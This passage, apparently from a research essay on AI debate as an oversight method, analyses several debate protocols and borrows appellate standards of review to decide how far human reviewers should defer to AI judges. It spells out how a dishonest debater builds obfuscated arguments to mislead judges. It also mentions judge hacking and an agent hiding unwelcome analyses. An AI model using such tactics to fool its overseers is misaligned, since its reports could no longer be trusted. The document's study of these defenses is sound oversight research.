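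Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to handle steps that depend on human judgment. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude any with clear methodological flaws. It excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the study is clearly flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters judge whether the study is clearly flawed, and the system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

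The number of raters depends on *K*, which measures how much small changes in the judgments can affect the final answer. With *K* = 1, shifting the probability of every judgment by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than one point. Even then, the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step and guarantees the right verdict only 60% of the time. The proof is meant to show that the number needn't grow with the length of the work, so the true requirement is probably far lower. But a number that is "constant" in such a theorem can still be far more human judgments than is practical to collect.

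### Tests with people and language models

The best evidence on how well people judge isolated steps is an experiment by Ought (2020), a research organisation. Experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote clearly true or clearly false claims about them. They supported each claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Other participants judged single steps without seeing the rest of the argument, and a claim passed only if every step passed.

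With the most favourable settings for combining the judgments, this method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly (69%), compared with 51% for calling every claim false. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results, and another choice gave 55%. Participants also disagreed widely about the same steps.

Some failures show why naming a step isn't enough. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The rest of the review made this fairly clear, but the second expert could answer only with short quotations, and it was hard to find one that showed the activists were adults.

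In another case, the reviewer was glad that a film banned in China was reaching audiences. The argument's conclusion was that the reviewer was glad the film's political message was spreading, but the reviewer cared about its artistic treatment of history. The argument was missing a step, and the second expert couldn't point this out by quoting the review.

A critic using ordinary language therefore has to both identify a faulty step and explain what is wrong with it. The formula log₂(*s*) + 3 doesn't account for this explanation, which lets persuasive writing influence the verdict again. However, Ought had participants judge every step, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge a single step chosen by an opponent.

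*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment with language models. Eight models wrote mathematics questions for one another, answered them, and criticised the answers. A critic had to identify a specific error and give evidence that a judge could check locally, such as a counterexample. It could also object that an answer left out something essential, which partly deals with the problem of missing steps. A panel of models ruled only on the critic's objection, and people decided when the panel's members disagreed.

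The resulting model rankings were stable, agreed well with those from ordinary benchmarks, and remained consistent when weaker models replaced the human judges. This suggests that judging one alleged error at a time is workable in mathematics, where an error can often be demonstrated briefly. But the study was designed to rank models, not to measure how much reading the method saves or how often a judge who reads one step reaches the same verdict as one who reads everything. Marro and colleagues also point out that an upheld objection shows an answer is wrong, but an answer may still be wrong if these critics raise no objection that is upheld.

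No published experiment seems to have tested the predicted reduction in the judge's work with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this as an open problem. Researchers could use formal proofs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, plant an error in half of them, and compare a judge who reads the whole proof with one who sees only the step a critic names. Software could check every verdict. If the second judge's accuracy held steady as the proofs grew, researchers could repeat the test with the same arguments in ordinary English to see how much of the reduction depends on exact rules.

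## When the flawed step is hard to find

Cross-examination works only if the critic can find the faulty step, which a critic with limited computing power may not be able to do.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored, is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong because a fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so he has to guess which range contains one. Alice divides that range into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach a single number. The judge checks it and finds that it isn't a factor, so Alice seems to be right. If Bob could reliably choose the right range each time, he could factor RSA-2048. The prime-counting debate from 2018 has the same weakness unless Bob can count the primes in each half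 himself.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) uses the RSA example to explain obfuscated arguments. The main difficulty is that an honest argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. In both cases, the other debater says that there must be a mistake somewhere but can't say where. A judge who ignores such vague objections will accept the obfuscated argument, while one who accepts them will let a dishonest critic defeat any long honest argument.

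Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would cause trouble. Bob could explain that failing to find a factor means little because factors are very hard to find, while a mistake in a short proof that the fast test works would be much easier to find. In other subjects, he may have no such explanation. An expert may distrust an approach after solving hundreds of similar problems, and that experience is hard to convey in a debate.

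### How the physics debates revealed the problem

Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI encountered this problem when they ran debates between people on short physics puzzles. Under their rules, the judge assumed an argument was correct unless a debater could show a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could exploit this with a very large and slightly flawed argument. Researchers had raised this possibility years earlier, but the new finding was that people could construct such arguments in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano report that this seemed possible for every physics question they were studying.

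The method starts with an answer that may be false. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these two claims in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

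The method is exact in formal logic. Suppose Alice argues for a false claim *F*. She picks a claim *A* that has an even chance of being true, and asserts "*A*" and "*A* implies *F*". Exactly one of these is false. To defend "*A*", she picks another uncertain claim *B* and asserts "*B* implies *A*" and "if *B* implies *A*, then *A*". She defends "*A* implies *F*" in the same way with a claim *C*. Exactly one of the four new assertions is false. After 20 rounds she has 1,048,576 assertions, and one is false. If nobody knows which of her chosen claims are true, Bob can only guess which assertion that is.

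Honest arguments on the physics questions were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano published two of them, and each had about 30 claims even though less than half of the argument was written out. On the most detailed claims, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

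This shows that obfuscation is possible but doesn't measure how often it succeeds. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers acknowledged that they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The benefit of obfuscation was also less clear in free-form debates, because a dishonest debater had easier tricks. Even so, UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the few main things that debate still needs.

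### Writing out the whole argument

Doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 form of cross-examination, avoids the problem because Alice has to write out her whole argument. Bob can then go through every step, predict what a person would say about it, and point out a false one.

The name refers to the limited work that the honest debater and the judge have to do. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T*, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. Alice can no longer use the RSA trick, because she would have to write a line for each of more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors.

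However, the argument must be short enough for the AI systems to write and check in full. This is realistic for a legal contract, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use as an example because a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. It may also be realistic for an agent's logs. But an AI system may reach an answer using concepts it learned from data, and a full explanation in steps that a layperson could judge might be impossibly long.

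Barnes and Christiano also point out that if the debaters have the resources to check every step, a developer could skip the debate and use a model that imitates human judgment to check the whole argument. The advantage of the debate is that a real person decides the disputed step.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the mistake

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol for arguments too long to write out. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and says which. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a person judges the last one.

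Alice earns most of her reward by predicting how Bob will contradict himself. Suppose Bob gave a claim a 10% chance of being true, and Alice says this is too low. She splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob's probabilities for them imply that the original claim is 80% likely. Alice then gains in proportion to the 70-percentage-point difference, and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, the scoring compares Bob's probability with the person's answer. The stakes rise from round to round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover what she lost earlier.

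Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she does the same again, he is wrong by about one. Alice gains very little, because she has to show where Bob is mistaken and she doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

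A dishonest Bob can treat an honest argument the same way. If the main claim requires all ten subclaims, and all ten are true, he can give each one a 90% probability and insist that one is false. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points wrong about each subclaim, so Alice again has little to gain by exposing him.

The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if the main answer is wrong with probability at most *ρε* whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument that needs all ten subclaims has a *ρ* of 10. If Alice has only unstable arguments, she loses even if she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

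*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in its main theorem that came from the first version's definition of stability. In the corrected theorem, an honest Alice with a stable argument earns an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of levels at which she splits a claim. If she sometimes gives wrong answers, a suitable Bob can hold her average to roughly that amount multiplied by her accuracy. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the amount is only 1/256, while the last round alone can move her score by up to 1. Training would therefore take many debates to distinguish honesty from dishonesty.

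It may also be hard to train a suitable Bob. The theorem shows that he exists and needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided there are few subclaims at each level. The bound on his computing needs includes a factor that grows eightfold with each extra subclaim and reaches about a billion with ten. The proof constructs him using a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and ordinary training would have to find him some other way.

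Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Irving said that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to make arguments Bob can't defend against.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train Llama models with one to eight billion parameters as prover and estimator. The debates were about reading-comprehension questions, and stronger models judged the final subclaims. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. After training, the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim it was supposed to split.

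Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. Their models were probably too small to test this. The prover barely changed during training, the debates were shallow, and none of the tests involved deliberate obfuscation. The result shows that the protocol is hard to get working with small models, but it is weak evidence about how well stronger debaters would cope with obfuscated arguments.

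### A protocol that limits sensitivity

In 2026, Li and colleagues, a group that includes Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. It works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into subclaims and says whether each one is true. A rule that both sides accepted beforehand must turn these answers into her main answer, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the main answer is to mistakes in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit *ρ*, Alice loses.
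3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice then has to defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way.
4. After *d* levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together. He doesn't have to know which subclaim is false, so it doesn't help Alice to split an easy question into subclaims that neither of them can answer.

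Suppose the agreed rule is that a claim is true if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrongly counting at least one-sixth of all the papers as support, because otherwise she would still have a majority. Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds. His chance of picking one she is wrong about is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, so *ρ* = 4.

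For other rules, Bob uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity. A set of subclaims is critical if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the main answer. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that the weights in every critical set add up to at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible total. That total is the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest *ρ* for which the argument is *ρ*-stable in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate.

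Bob then picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's main answer is wrong, the subclaims she is wrong about form a critical set, because correcting them would correct the main answer. The weights in this set add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most *ρ*, so Bob picks a wrong subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

When Bob picks a subclaim that Alice is wrong about, she has to defend another false answer at the next level. The chance that this continues down to the person's judgment is at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With *ρ* = 4 and *d* = 3 levels, one run has at least a 1/64 chance of catching Alice. About 293 independent runs have at least a 99% chance of catching her at least once, since (63/64)²⁹³ is about 1%. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, an exhaustive search would follow 99³, or 970,299, paths.

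The saving depends heavily on how close the majority is. The table assumes that Alice claims support from the same number of subclaims, out of 99, at each of three levels. It uses exact counts, so the figure for 66 subclaims is slightly lower than 293.

| Subclaims Alice says are true | Fewest that must be false if she is lying | *ρ* | Runs for a 99% chance of catching her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 34 |
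| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 268 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 3,545 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

If Alice claims only 50 of the 99, a single false subclaim overturns her majority, and she can hide it anywhere among the 50. Random checks then have no advantage, and Bob would do better to follow all 125,000 paths through the subclaims she relies on, which is certain to catch her. With a limit of *ρ* = 4, he doesn't have to search, because Alice loses as soon as she makes such an argument.

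### The work left for the judge

A judge with an hour to decide 293 final claims would have about 12 seconds for each. If the judge had an independent 1% chance of error on each claim, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 runs about 95% of the time.

Both problems would be smaller if Bob could predict the judge's answers, as doubly-efficient debate assumes. He could run the 293 searches against copies of Alice and show the judge only one that ended in a false claim. The judge would then decide one claim, and an honest Alice would need only one correct human judgment instead of 293. This would extend the protocol by Li and colleagues and would need testing, but it seems to fit their proof.

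Someone also has to check that the subclaims are the right ones. In the example, Alice lists the papers, and if she leaves out a hundred that disagree with her, two-thirds of those on her list may support a false claim. Li and colleagues assume that the agreed rule rejects such a split and that a person can easily confirm that it does. In the running example, the agent could defend its conclusion with a list of analyses that omits the nineteen unwelcome ones. Before using the protocol, the judge would need an independent way to confirm that the list is complete.

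### A stronger guarantee for honesty

The new protocol gives each debater a dominant strategy, which works whatever the other debater does. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins if she can answer all her subclaims. An honest Bob can use one method of choosing subclaims against every Alice.

Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. For every dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that can keep her reward low, but he may need a different one for each Alice. If Alice changes during training, Bob has to adapt, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to Alice.

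Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty on average over many questions, so Alice may still gain by lying on some of them, whereas the protocol by Li and colleagues limits how much she can gain by lying on any one question. This per-question limit matters more when people want a verdict on one piece of work than when they want a training signal.

However, honesty can be a dominant strategy and win only slightly more often than dishonesty. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, a dishonest Alice may have a 63 in 64 chance of winning a single run, while an honest Alice always wins. A training process that ran each debate once would have to learn from a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues argue that dominant strategies are much easier to train, which is plausible, but they report no experiments.

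### Why no protocol can check much less

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can work with much less checking in their setting. Suppose an argument has *d* levels and a sensitivity of at least *ρ* at every split. Any method that is right with probability at least 1 − *ε* must check the final claims at least (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*ᵈ times. For 99% reliability with *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the minimum is 63 checks, compared with 293 runs of their protocol.

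Suppose a checker makes *m* checks of an argument whose conclusion is right. There is always some critical set of final claims from which the checker has at most an *m*/*ρ*ᵈ chance of checking even one. If the correct answers to those claims were reversed, the conclusion would be wrong, but the checker would usually see exactly the same thing as before. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has help from an honest Bob.

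The checks include Bob's own predictions of what a person would say, so the bound applies to the total amount of searching, and the judge can still do only a small part of it. The bound is therefore consistent with doubly-efficient debate, in which the person judges very little but Bob goes through everything.

The proof assumes that human judgment is a black box, which people can question but not look inside, and that all the final claims are different. A protocol could avoid the bound by using known structure in the judgments. Li and colleagues cite a method published in July 2026 by Chen, Kalai and Xi that does this in one version and needs only one AI system and no opponent. But their method requires a description of the whole calculation at the start, whereas Alice can split claims as she goes.

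### True claims that the limit excludes

An argument that rests on a single fact can satisfy the sensitivity limit, because *ρ* is 1 and Bob knows where to look. The difficult arguments are those that any one of many facts could overturn. For example, if a bill passes by 50 votes to 49, an argument that counts the votes has a *ρ* of 50, even though the bill really did pass.

This creates an imbalance in the running example. Suppose the logs have 1,000 entries and the question is whether the agent hid an unwelcome result. If it did, Alice can point to one entry, and her argument has a *ρ* of 1. If it did not, her argument depends on all 1,000 entries being innocent, and *ρ* is 1,000. With a limit of 4, she can prove guilt but cannot prove innocence, at least not by going through the entries in one step. So when Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive, the judge should not conclude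 that her answer is false.

Splitting the argument into smaller stages doesn't avoid the work. Alice could divide 1,024 entries into halves, then quarters, and so on, with *ρ* = 2 each time. Each split is within the limit, but over ten levels they multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Bob would need about 4,700 random runs to have a 99% chance of finding a single flawed entry, so he might as well read all 1,024 entries.

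Li and colleagues defend the limit by saying that people should distrust an argument that relies on many imprecise human judgments and would fail if any one of them were wrong. Their defense is reasonable when the subclaims are about the quality of published studies, but less convincing when each subclaim is precise, as in a mathematical proof or a count of recorded votes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the less precise ones. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the 1,000 log entries because Bob can read them all.

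Sometimes Alice can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion, and she needs only one that is stable enough. For the vote, she could cite the official result, a recount and the losing side's own tally, and argue that the claim is true if at least two of them support it. If all three do, *ρ* is 1.5. Similarly, a developer could have separate systems record an agent's work, so that an honest agent has more than one way to show that it hid nothing. The sources would have to be independent, because three copies of one faulty log would all contain the same mistake. Brown-Cohen and Irving list as open questions how often independent evidence is available and whether human judges can recognise it.

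In the discussion of their post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She said the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post and excludes proofs in which every step must be correct. She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

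Her example of knowledge that may have no compact, stable argument is unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translated examples. The model may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across millions of others, without being able to give a short list of reasons. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau suggested measuring how common such cases are with a set of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters, but not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different but valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook author would naturally choose. Researchers could then see how often a stable argument for that exists.

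## How far to defer to someone who read more

A judge with only an hour may be unable to check a disputed step, or may find that it makes sense only in light of the rest of the record. In the running example, a model could instead read all the agent's logs, hear the agent and the critic, and give a verdict with reasons. A person would then review that verdict using a compressed case. If the two disagree, the person has to choose between their own view and that of a model that has read more.

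Appeals courts make this choice all the time, and the standard of review tells them how much to defer.

### Three standards of review

An appeals court decides questions of law, such as what a statute means, *de novo*, meaning afresh and without deference to the trial judge. It reviews the judge's findings of fact for clear error. According to the Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019), it overturns a finding only if the evidence as a whole leaves it "with the definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed".

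Trial judges have discretion over many other decisions, such as how to run the trial. The appeals court reviews these decisions for abuse of discretion. It reverses if the judge ignored a relevant factor, relied on an irrelevant one or got the law wrong, but seldom just because it would have chosen differently. The last column of the table lists a possible counterpart in AI oversight for each standard.

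| Standard | What it covers in court | When the appeals court reverses | A similar question about the research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo | Law | When it disagrees | Must a report mention discarded analyses? |
| Clear error | Facts | When it is firmly convinced of a mistake | Did run 7 use the real data? |
| Abuse of discretion | Managing the trial | When the choice was outside the acceptable range | Should the critic get another round? |

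Some questions mix law and fact, such as whether threats against an asylum applicant amounted to persecution. An immigration judge hears the applicant, the Board of Immigration Appeals can review the decision, and the loser can then go to a federal appeals court, as SCOTUSblog explains. The Supreme Court recently decided how closely appeals courts should review a finding on persecution. According to The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026), the Court told them to defer on the whole question, including how the statute applies to the facts, because the statute's history suggested that Congress wanted this.

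Bosse (1997) argues in *Standards of Review* that looking for the true nature of "fact" and "law" is futile. In his view, courts attach these labels after deciding on policy grounds who should have the last word. The designer of an oversight system can skip the labels and ask who is better placed to answer each question.

### Why appeals courts defer on facts

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) gives the main arguments for deference. In 1975 a committee of four men and one woman, choosing a recreation director for a small North Carolina city, picked a 24-year-old man with a new degree in physical education over the only female applicant, a 39-year-old schoolteacher. After a two-day trial, the judge found that she was better qualified and that the committee had rejected her because of her sex. The appeals court read the same record, concluded that the job was mainly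 about athletics, and reversed.

The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's verdict. In its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the Court accepted that both views of the job were plausible. Neither would have been a clear error, so the trial judge's view had to stand.

Another finding depended on a remark to the successful applicant about how his new wife would feel about the job. The trial judge took it as a joke, while the appeals court took it as evidence that the committee had questioned men about their spouses too. The Supreme Court pointed out that the witness's tone of voice might have settled this, and a transcript doesn't record tone.

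In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, the Court also gave reasons that don't depend on seeing witnesses. Trial judges become good at finding facts because they do it constantly. Repeating their work would take a huge amount of judicial resources and add very little accuracy, and the parties have already had to put their full effort into persuading one judge. For these reasons, the Court said the same rule applies when all the evidence is on paper. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but declined to endorse this part.

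His doubt is relevant to AI oversight, where nearly all the evidence is text and a model judge sees no faces. The model judge's advantage over a reviewer is that it has read more, which matters only when the answer depends on material the reviewer hasn't seen. The reviewer has little reason to defer in a dispute about one log entry they can open, but much more reason to defer when the dispute is about whether anything in the logs contradicts the report.

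A reviewer also needs to know that the verdict is the judge's own work. In *Anderson*, the trial judge announced the result and then asked the winner's lawyers to draft the detailed findings. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy such drafts, especially when the drafts state conclusions without citing the record. It let these findings stand because the judge had set out the main points first, the losing side had replied at length, and the final version differed considerably from the draft. A model that paraphrases the winning debater's last speech gives the reviewer no independent judgment to defer to. The developer could require the model to give its own reasons and cite the log for each finding.

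### The cost of reading the whole record

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988) deals more directly with the work of reading a record again. Tenants had sued the government over a housing subsidy, and the government had settled. The tenants then asked it to pay their lawyers' fees, which the law required unless the government's position had been "substantially justified". The trial judge found that it had not been.

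The Supreme Court reviewed this finding only for abuse of discretion. The Court explained in its opinion, available on Justia, that a trial judge may learn things from settlement talks that never enter the record. Even where the record is complete, an appeals court might have to read all of it to answer a side question about fees. The circumstances that bear on the question also vary too much for anyone to write a general rule yet.

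The Court acknowledged that large consequences might justify closer review, and the trial judge had awarded more than $1.1 million. But the median award under this law was less than $3,000, and the Court wanted a rule that suited ordinary cases. A developer has less need for a uniform rule and could ask for closer review whenever a report will guide an expensive or dangerous decision.

A court that defers to a trial judge can still overturn some of that judge's rulings. In the same case, the Supreme Court upheld the finding about the government's position but threw out the fee amount, because the trial judge had raised the hourly rate for reasons the law did not allow.

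### Arguments over fresh review of law

The usual defence of de novo review is that law should be the same for everyone. Storm's 2009 article *The Standard of Review Does Matter* quotes Judge Richard Posner's argument that deference on legal questions would make the law depend on which trial judge heard the case. *Erie On Appeal* adds that appeals judges can concentrate on the legal question because they don't have to hear evidence, and that a panel of three is less likely to make a mistake than one judge. In *Salve Regina College v. Russell* (1991), the Supreme Court rejected any deference where de novo review applies, even to a local judge who might know the state's law better.

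Oldfather, in *Universal De Novo Review*, doubts that these arguments justify fresh review of every legal question. Appeals judges aren't always better placed to answer them, and growing caseloads have taken away much of the time for reflection that was supposed to be their advantage. They may also create a bad rule because the case in front of them is unusual or the lawyers have given them too little to work with. Oldfather thinks universal fresh review might still be defensible as a simple rule that does more good than harm. But he suggests letting appeals courts defer on some new questions when they have reason to think they would make worse law than the trial judge.

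A wrong finding about run 7 affects one report, while a model that never requires discarded analyses to be disclosed will repeat that mistake in every report it judges. This is a good reason for people to set such rules themselves. But a person who has spent an hour on one odd case may well write a bad rule, so it would be better to look at several cases first.

### Whether the stated standard changes outcomes

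Storm tested whether standards of review matter in practice, using 1,539 issues from civil appeals that Illinois courts decided in published opinions between 2005 and 2007. The appeals courts upheld 63% of the rulings they reviewed de novo and 77% of those they reviewed for abuse of discretion. They upheld 73% of findings of fact, which Illinois courts review under the "manifest weight of the evidence" test. They upheld 62% of the rulings they reviewed under Illinois's version of clear error, but there were only 37 of these.

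Storm takes this as evidence that judges apply the standards consistently. The pattern fits that explanation, but the study doesn't show how the same rulings would have fared under another standard. Trial judges may simply make more mistakes about law. But lawyers also know the standard before they appeal and probably drop many hopeless challenges to discretionary rulings, which would make the standard's effect look smaller than it is. *Deference Realities* (2026), which uses about 500,000 published cases to study how courts review government agencies, also warns that an agency's win rate is hard to interpret.

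Huang's *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011) has better evidence on a different influence, workload. From 2002, a surge of cases from one federal agency raised the caseloads of two appeals courts by more than 40% and barely affected the others. Those two courts then began to overturn trial judges less often in ordinary civil cases unrelated to the surge. They were apparently applying the same standard of review more deferentially.

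The same could easily happen to people who review AI verdicts. As the queue grows, they may approve more verdicts without anyone deciding that they should. A developer who sees fewer reversals might conclude that the model judge has improved. To tell the difference, the developer could slip some verdicts known to be wrong into the queue and compare how many the reviewers catch in busy and quiet weeks.

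The reviewer's own views matter too. *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases* argues that judges who repeatedly hear asylum appeals become better at supervising the agency, but don't necessarily use this ability in a politically neutral way.

Posner, whom Bosse also quotes, suspects that in practice judges use only two standards, deferring and not deferring. If trained judges can't apply finer distinctions, a human reviewer of AI verdicts probably can't either. A numerical standard may be more useful than a phrase such as "clear error", provided someone has measured how accurate the reviewer and the AI judge are.

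### When the two judges disagree

Suppose the model that reads everything is right 85% of the time, and the person who reads the compressed case is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that half the reports are sound and half are flawed, and that the two judges' mistakes are independent. The model is right and the person wrong in 0.85 × 0.30, or 25.5%, of cases. The person is right and the model wrong in 0.15 × 0.70, or 10.5%. They disagree in 36% of cases, and the model is right in 25.5/36 of these, or about 71%.

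A person who always followed their own view would reduce accuracy from 85% to 70%. But their confidence varies from case to case, and sometimes it should prevail. Let *q* be the probability they would give to a flaw after reading the compressed case but before learning the model's verdict. If the model then accepts the report, the odds of a flaw become

*q*/(1 − *q*) × 0.15/0.85.

These odds favour a flaw only if *q* is above 85%, so the person should reverse the model only when they are more than 85% confident that it is wrong. This is a numerical version of the clear-error standard. It works whether flaws are rare or common, as long as the person accounts for their frequency in *q*.

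The gain from this rule is modest. Suppose the person is right 95% of the time in the fifth of cases where they feel sure and about 64% of the time in the rest, for an average of 70%. If they decide the sure cases and defer in the others, overall accuracy is 87%, two points higher than the model's alone. They reverse fewer than 4% of the model's verdicts.

If their errors were independent, three people who read the same compressed case and voted would be right 78% of the time, and it would take seven to do better than the model. In practice, even seven might not be enough, because a misleading excerpt would probably fool several of them at once.

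Disagreements between the person and the model are useful even when the person should defer to the model, because they make up 36% of cases but contain 70% of the model's mistakes. When the two agree, they are right 93% of the time. If someone who is right 95% of the time read the whole record and decided each disputed case, overall accuracy would rise to about 94%.

### Errors that both judges share

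All of this assumes that the errors are independent, which is unlikely. The two judges hear the same debaters, and the compressed case may contain a summary by the first judge. If the reviewer is also a model, it may have learned the same mistakes in training. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on AI agents that work on long tasks, warns of a similar problem when an agent's training and evaluation signals rest on the same assumptions about progress.

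The next table keeps the two judges' accuracy at 85% and 70% but changes how often they are wrong together.

| Both judges are wrong | First judge is right when they disagree | Verdict is right when they agree | First judge's mistakes that lead to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% of cases (independent) | 71% | 93% | 70% |
| 10% of cases | 80% | 87% | 33% |
| 15% of cases | 100% | 82% | 0% |

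Shared errors make the first judge look better. In the last row, the reviewer is wrong whenever the first judge is, so the first judge is right in every disagreement. The review no longer catches any mistakes, and a verdict both judges agree on is less likely to be correct than the first judge's verdict was on its own. A developer who looked only at disputed cases would miss this and conclude that the reviewer should always defer.

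The reviewer's evidence should be as different as possible from the first judge's. The critic could choose the excerpts without seeing the first judge's reasons, and the reviewer could record a view before reading the verdict. The reviewer might also be a model from another developer, although different models can still make the same mistakes.

### A first judge whom the debaters can fool

Unlike most trial judges, a model judge in debate training faces the same two debaters many times while they adjust to whatever worked. Its accuracy can therefore fall through judge hacking after someone has measured it. Wang's frozen judges, for example, ended up accepting between half and nearly all of the wrong answers.

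Suppose the first judge now accepts 98% of sound reports but also 60% of flawed ones. With equal numbers of sound and flawed reports, only 62% of the reports it accepts are sound, so the reviewer should overturn an acceptance when more than 62% confident of a flaw. The judge's rejections are still right 95% of the time. If critics had learned to fool the judge instead, its rejections would deserve less deference.

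A reviewer who keeps using the old 85% threshold would defer to the acceptance when 75% confident of a flaw, even though the chance of a flaw, given both views, is about 65%. The developer should therefore use recent debates to measure the first judge's errors separately for acceptances and rejections, and update the thresholds as training continues.

### Questions of value

The first judge's extra reading helps much less with questions of value. The judge can learn from the logs that the agent ran nineteen other analyses, but not whether users would rather have a short report or a full account of everything the agent tried. That question may have no correct answer, in which case the first judge's 85% accuracy doesn't apply to it, and the people who will live with the decision have some right to make it themselves.

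A reviewer who decides afresh can still consider the first judge's reasoning. An appeals court considers the trial judge's legal reasoning, and a person could read the model's reasons without giving its conclusion any weight.

If there are too many value questions for people to decide, the courts' approach to discretion suggests a compromise. *Standards of Review* (Davis, 2000) describes Maurice Rosenberg's image of a trial judge who roams freely in a pasture until a higher court fences off a corner. Appeals courts leave a new kind of question to trial judges at first, watch how they handle it, and make a rule once they see a pattern. A model could decide early disputes about disclosure provisionally, and people could set a rule after seeing fifty of them. This would also answer Oldfather's worry about rules based on one unusual case. In the meantime, however, the model's choices might shape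 what people regard as normal.

### Tiered AI systems

Some AI systems already pass only part of the work to a higher tier, and their results show how a tier can fail. In the mathematics benchmark by Marro and colleagues, people ruled only on objections that divided the panel of models, so they never saw mistakes that all the models shared. The component in *From Lossy to Verified* sometimes failed to detect that it needed to go back to the original conversation on hard questions. A second tier also does little if it nearly always approves, as in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, where the judge almost never used its power to reject an answer that the advisers had agreed on.

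None of these systems had a model read a very long adversarial record and a person review its verdict under a fixed standard. A good test would use agent runs with planted flaws and compare three instructions to the human reviewers: decide from scratch, reverse the verdict only if firmly convinced it is wrong, and reverse it only if the probability that it is wrong is above a stated level. Given Huang's result, the test should also vary the reviewers' workload.

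### Who should lose when doubt remains

Storm notes that the standard of review is separate from the standard of proof. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a party to win in the first place, and the burden of proof determines which party loses if the evidence falls short.

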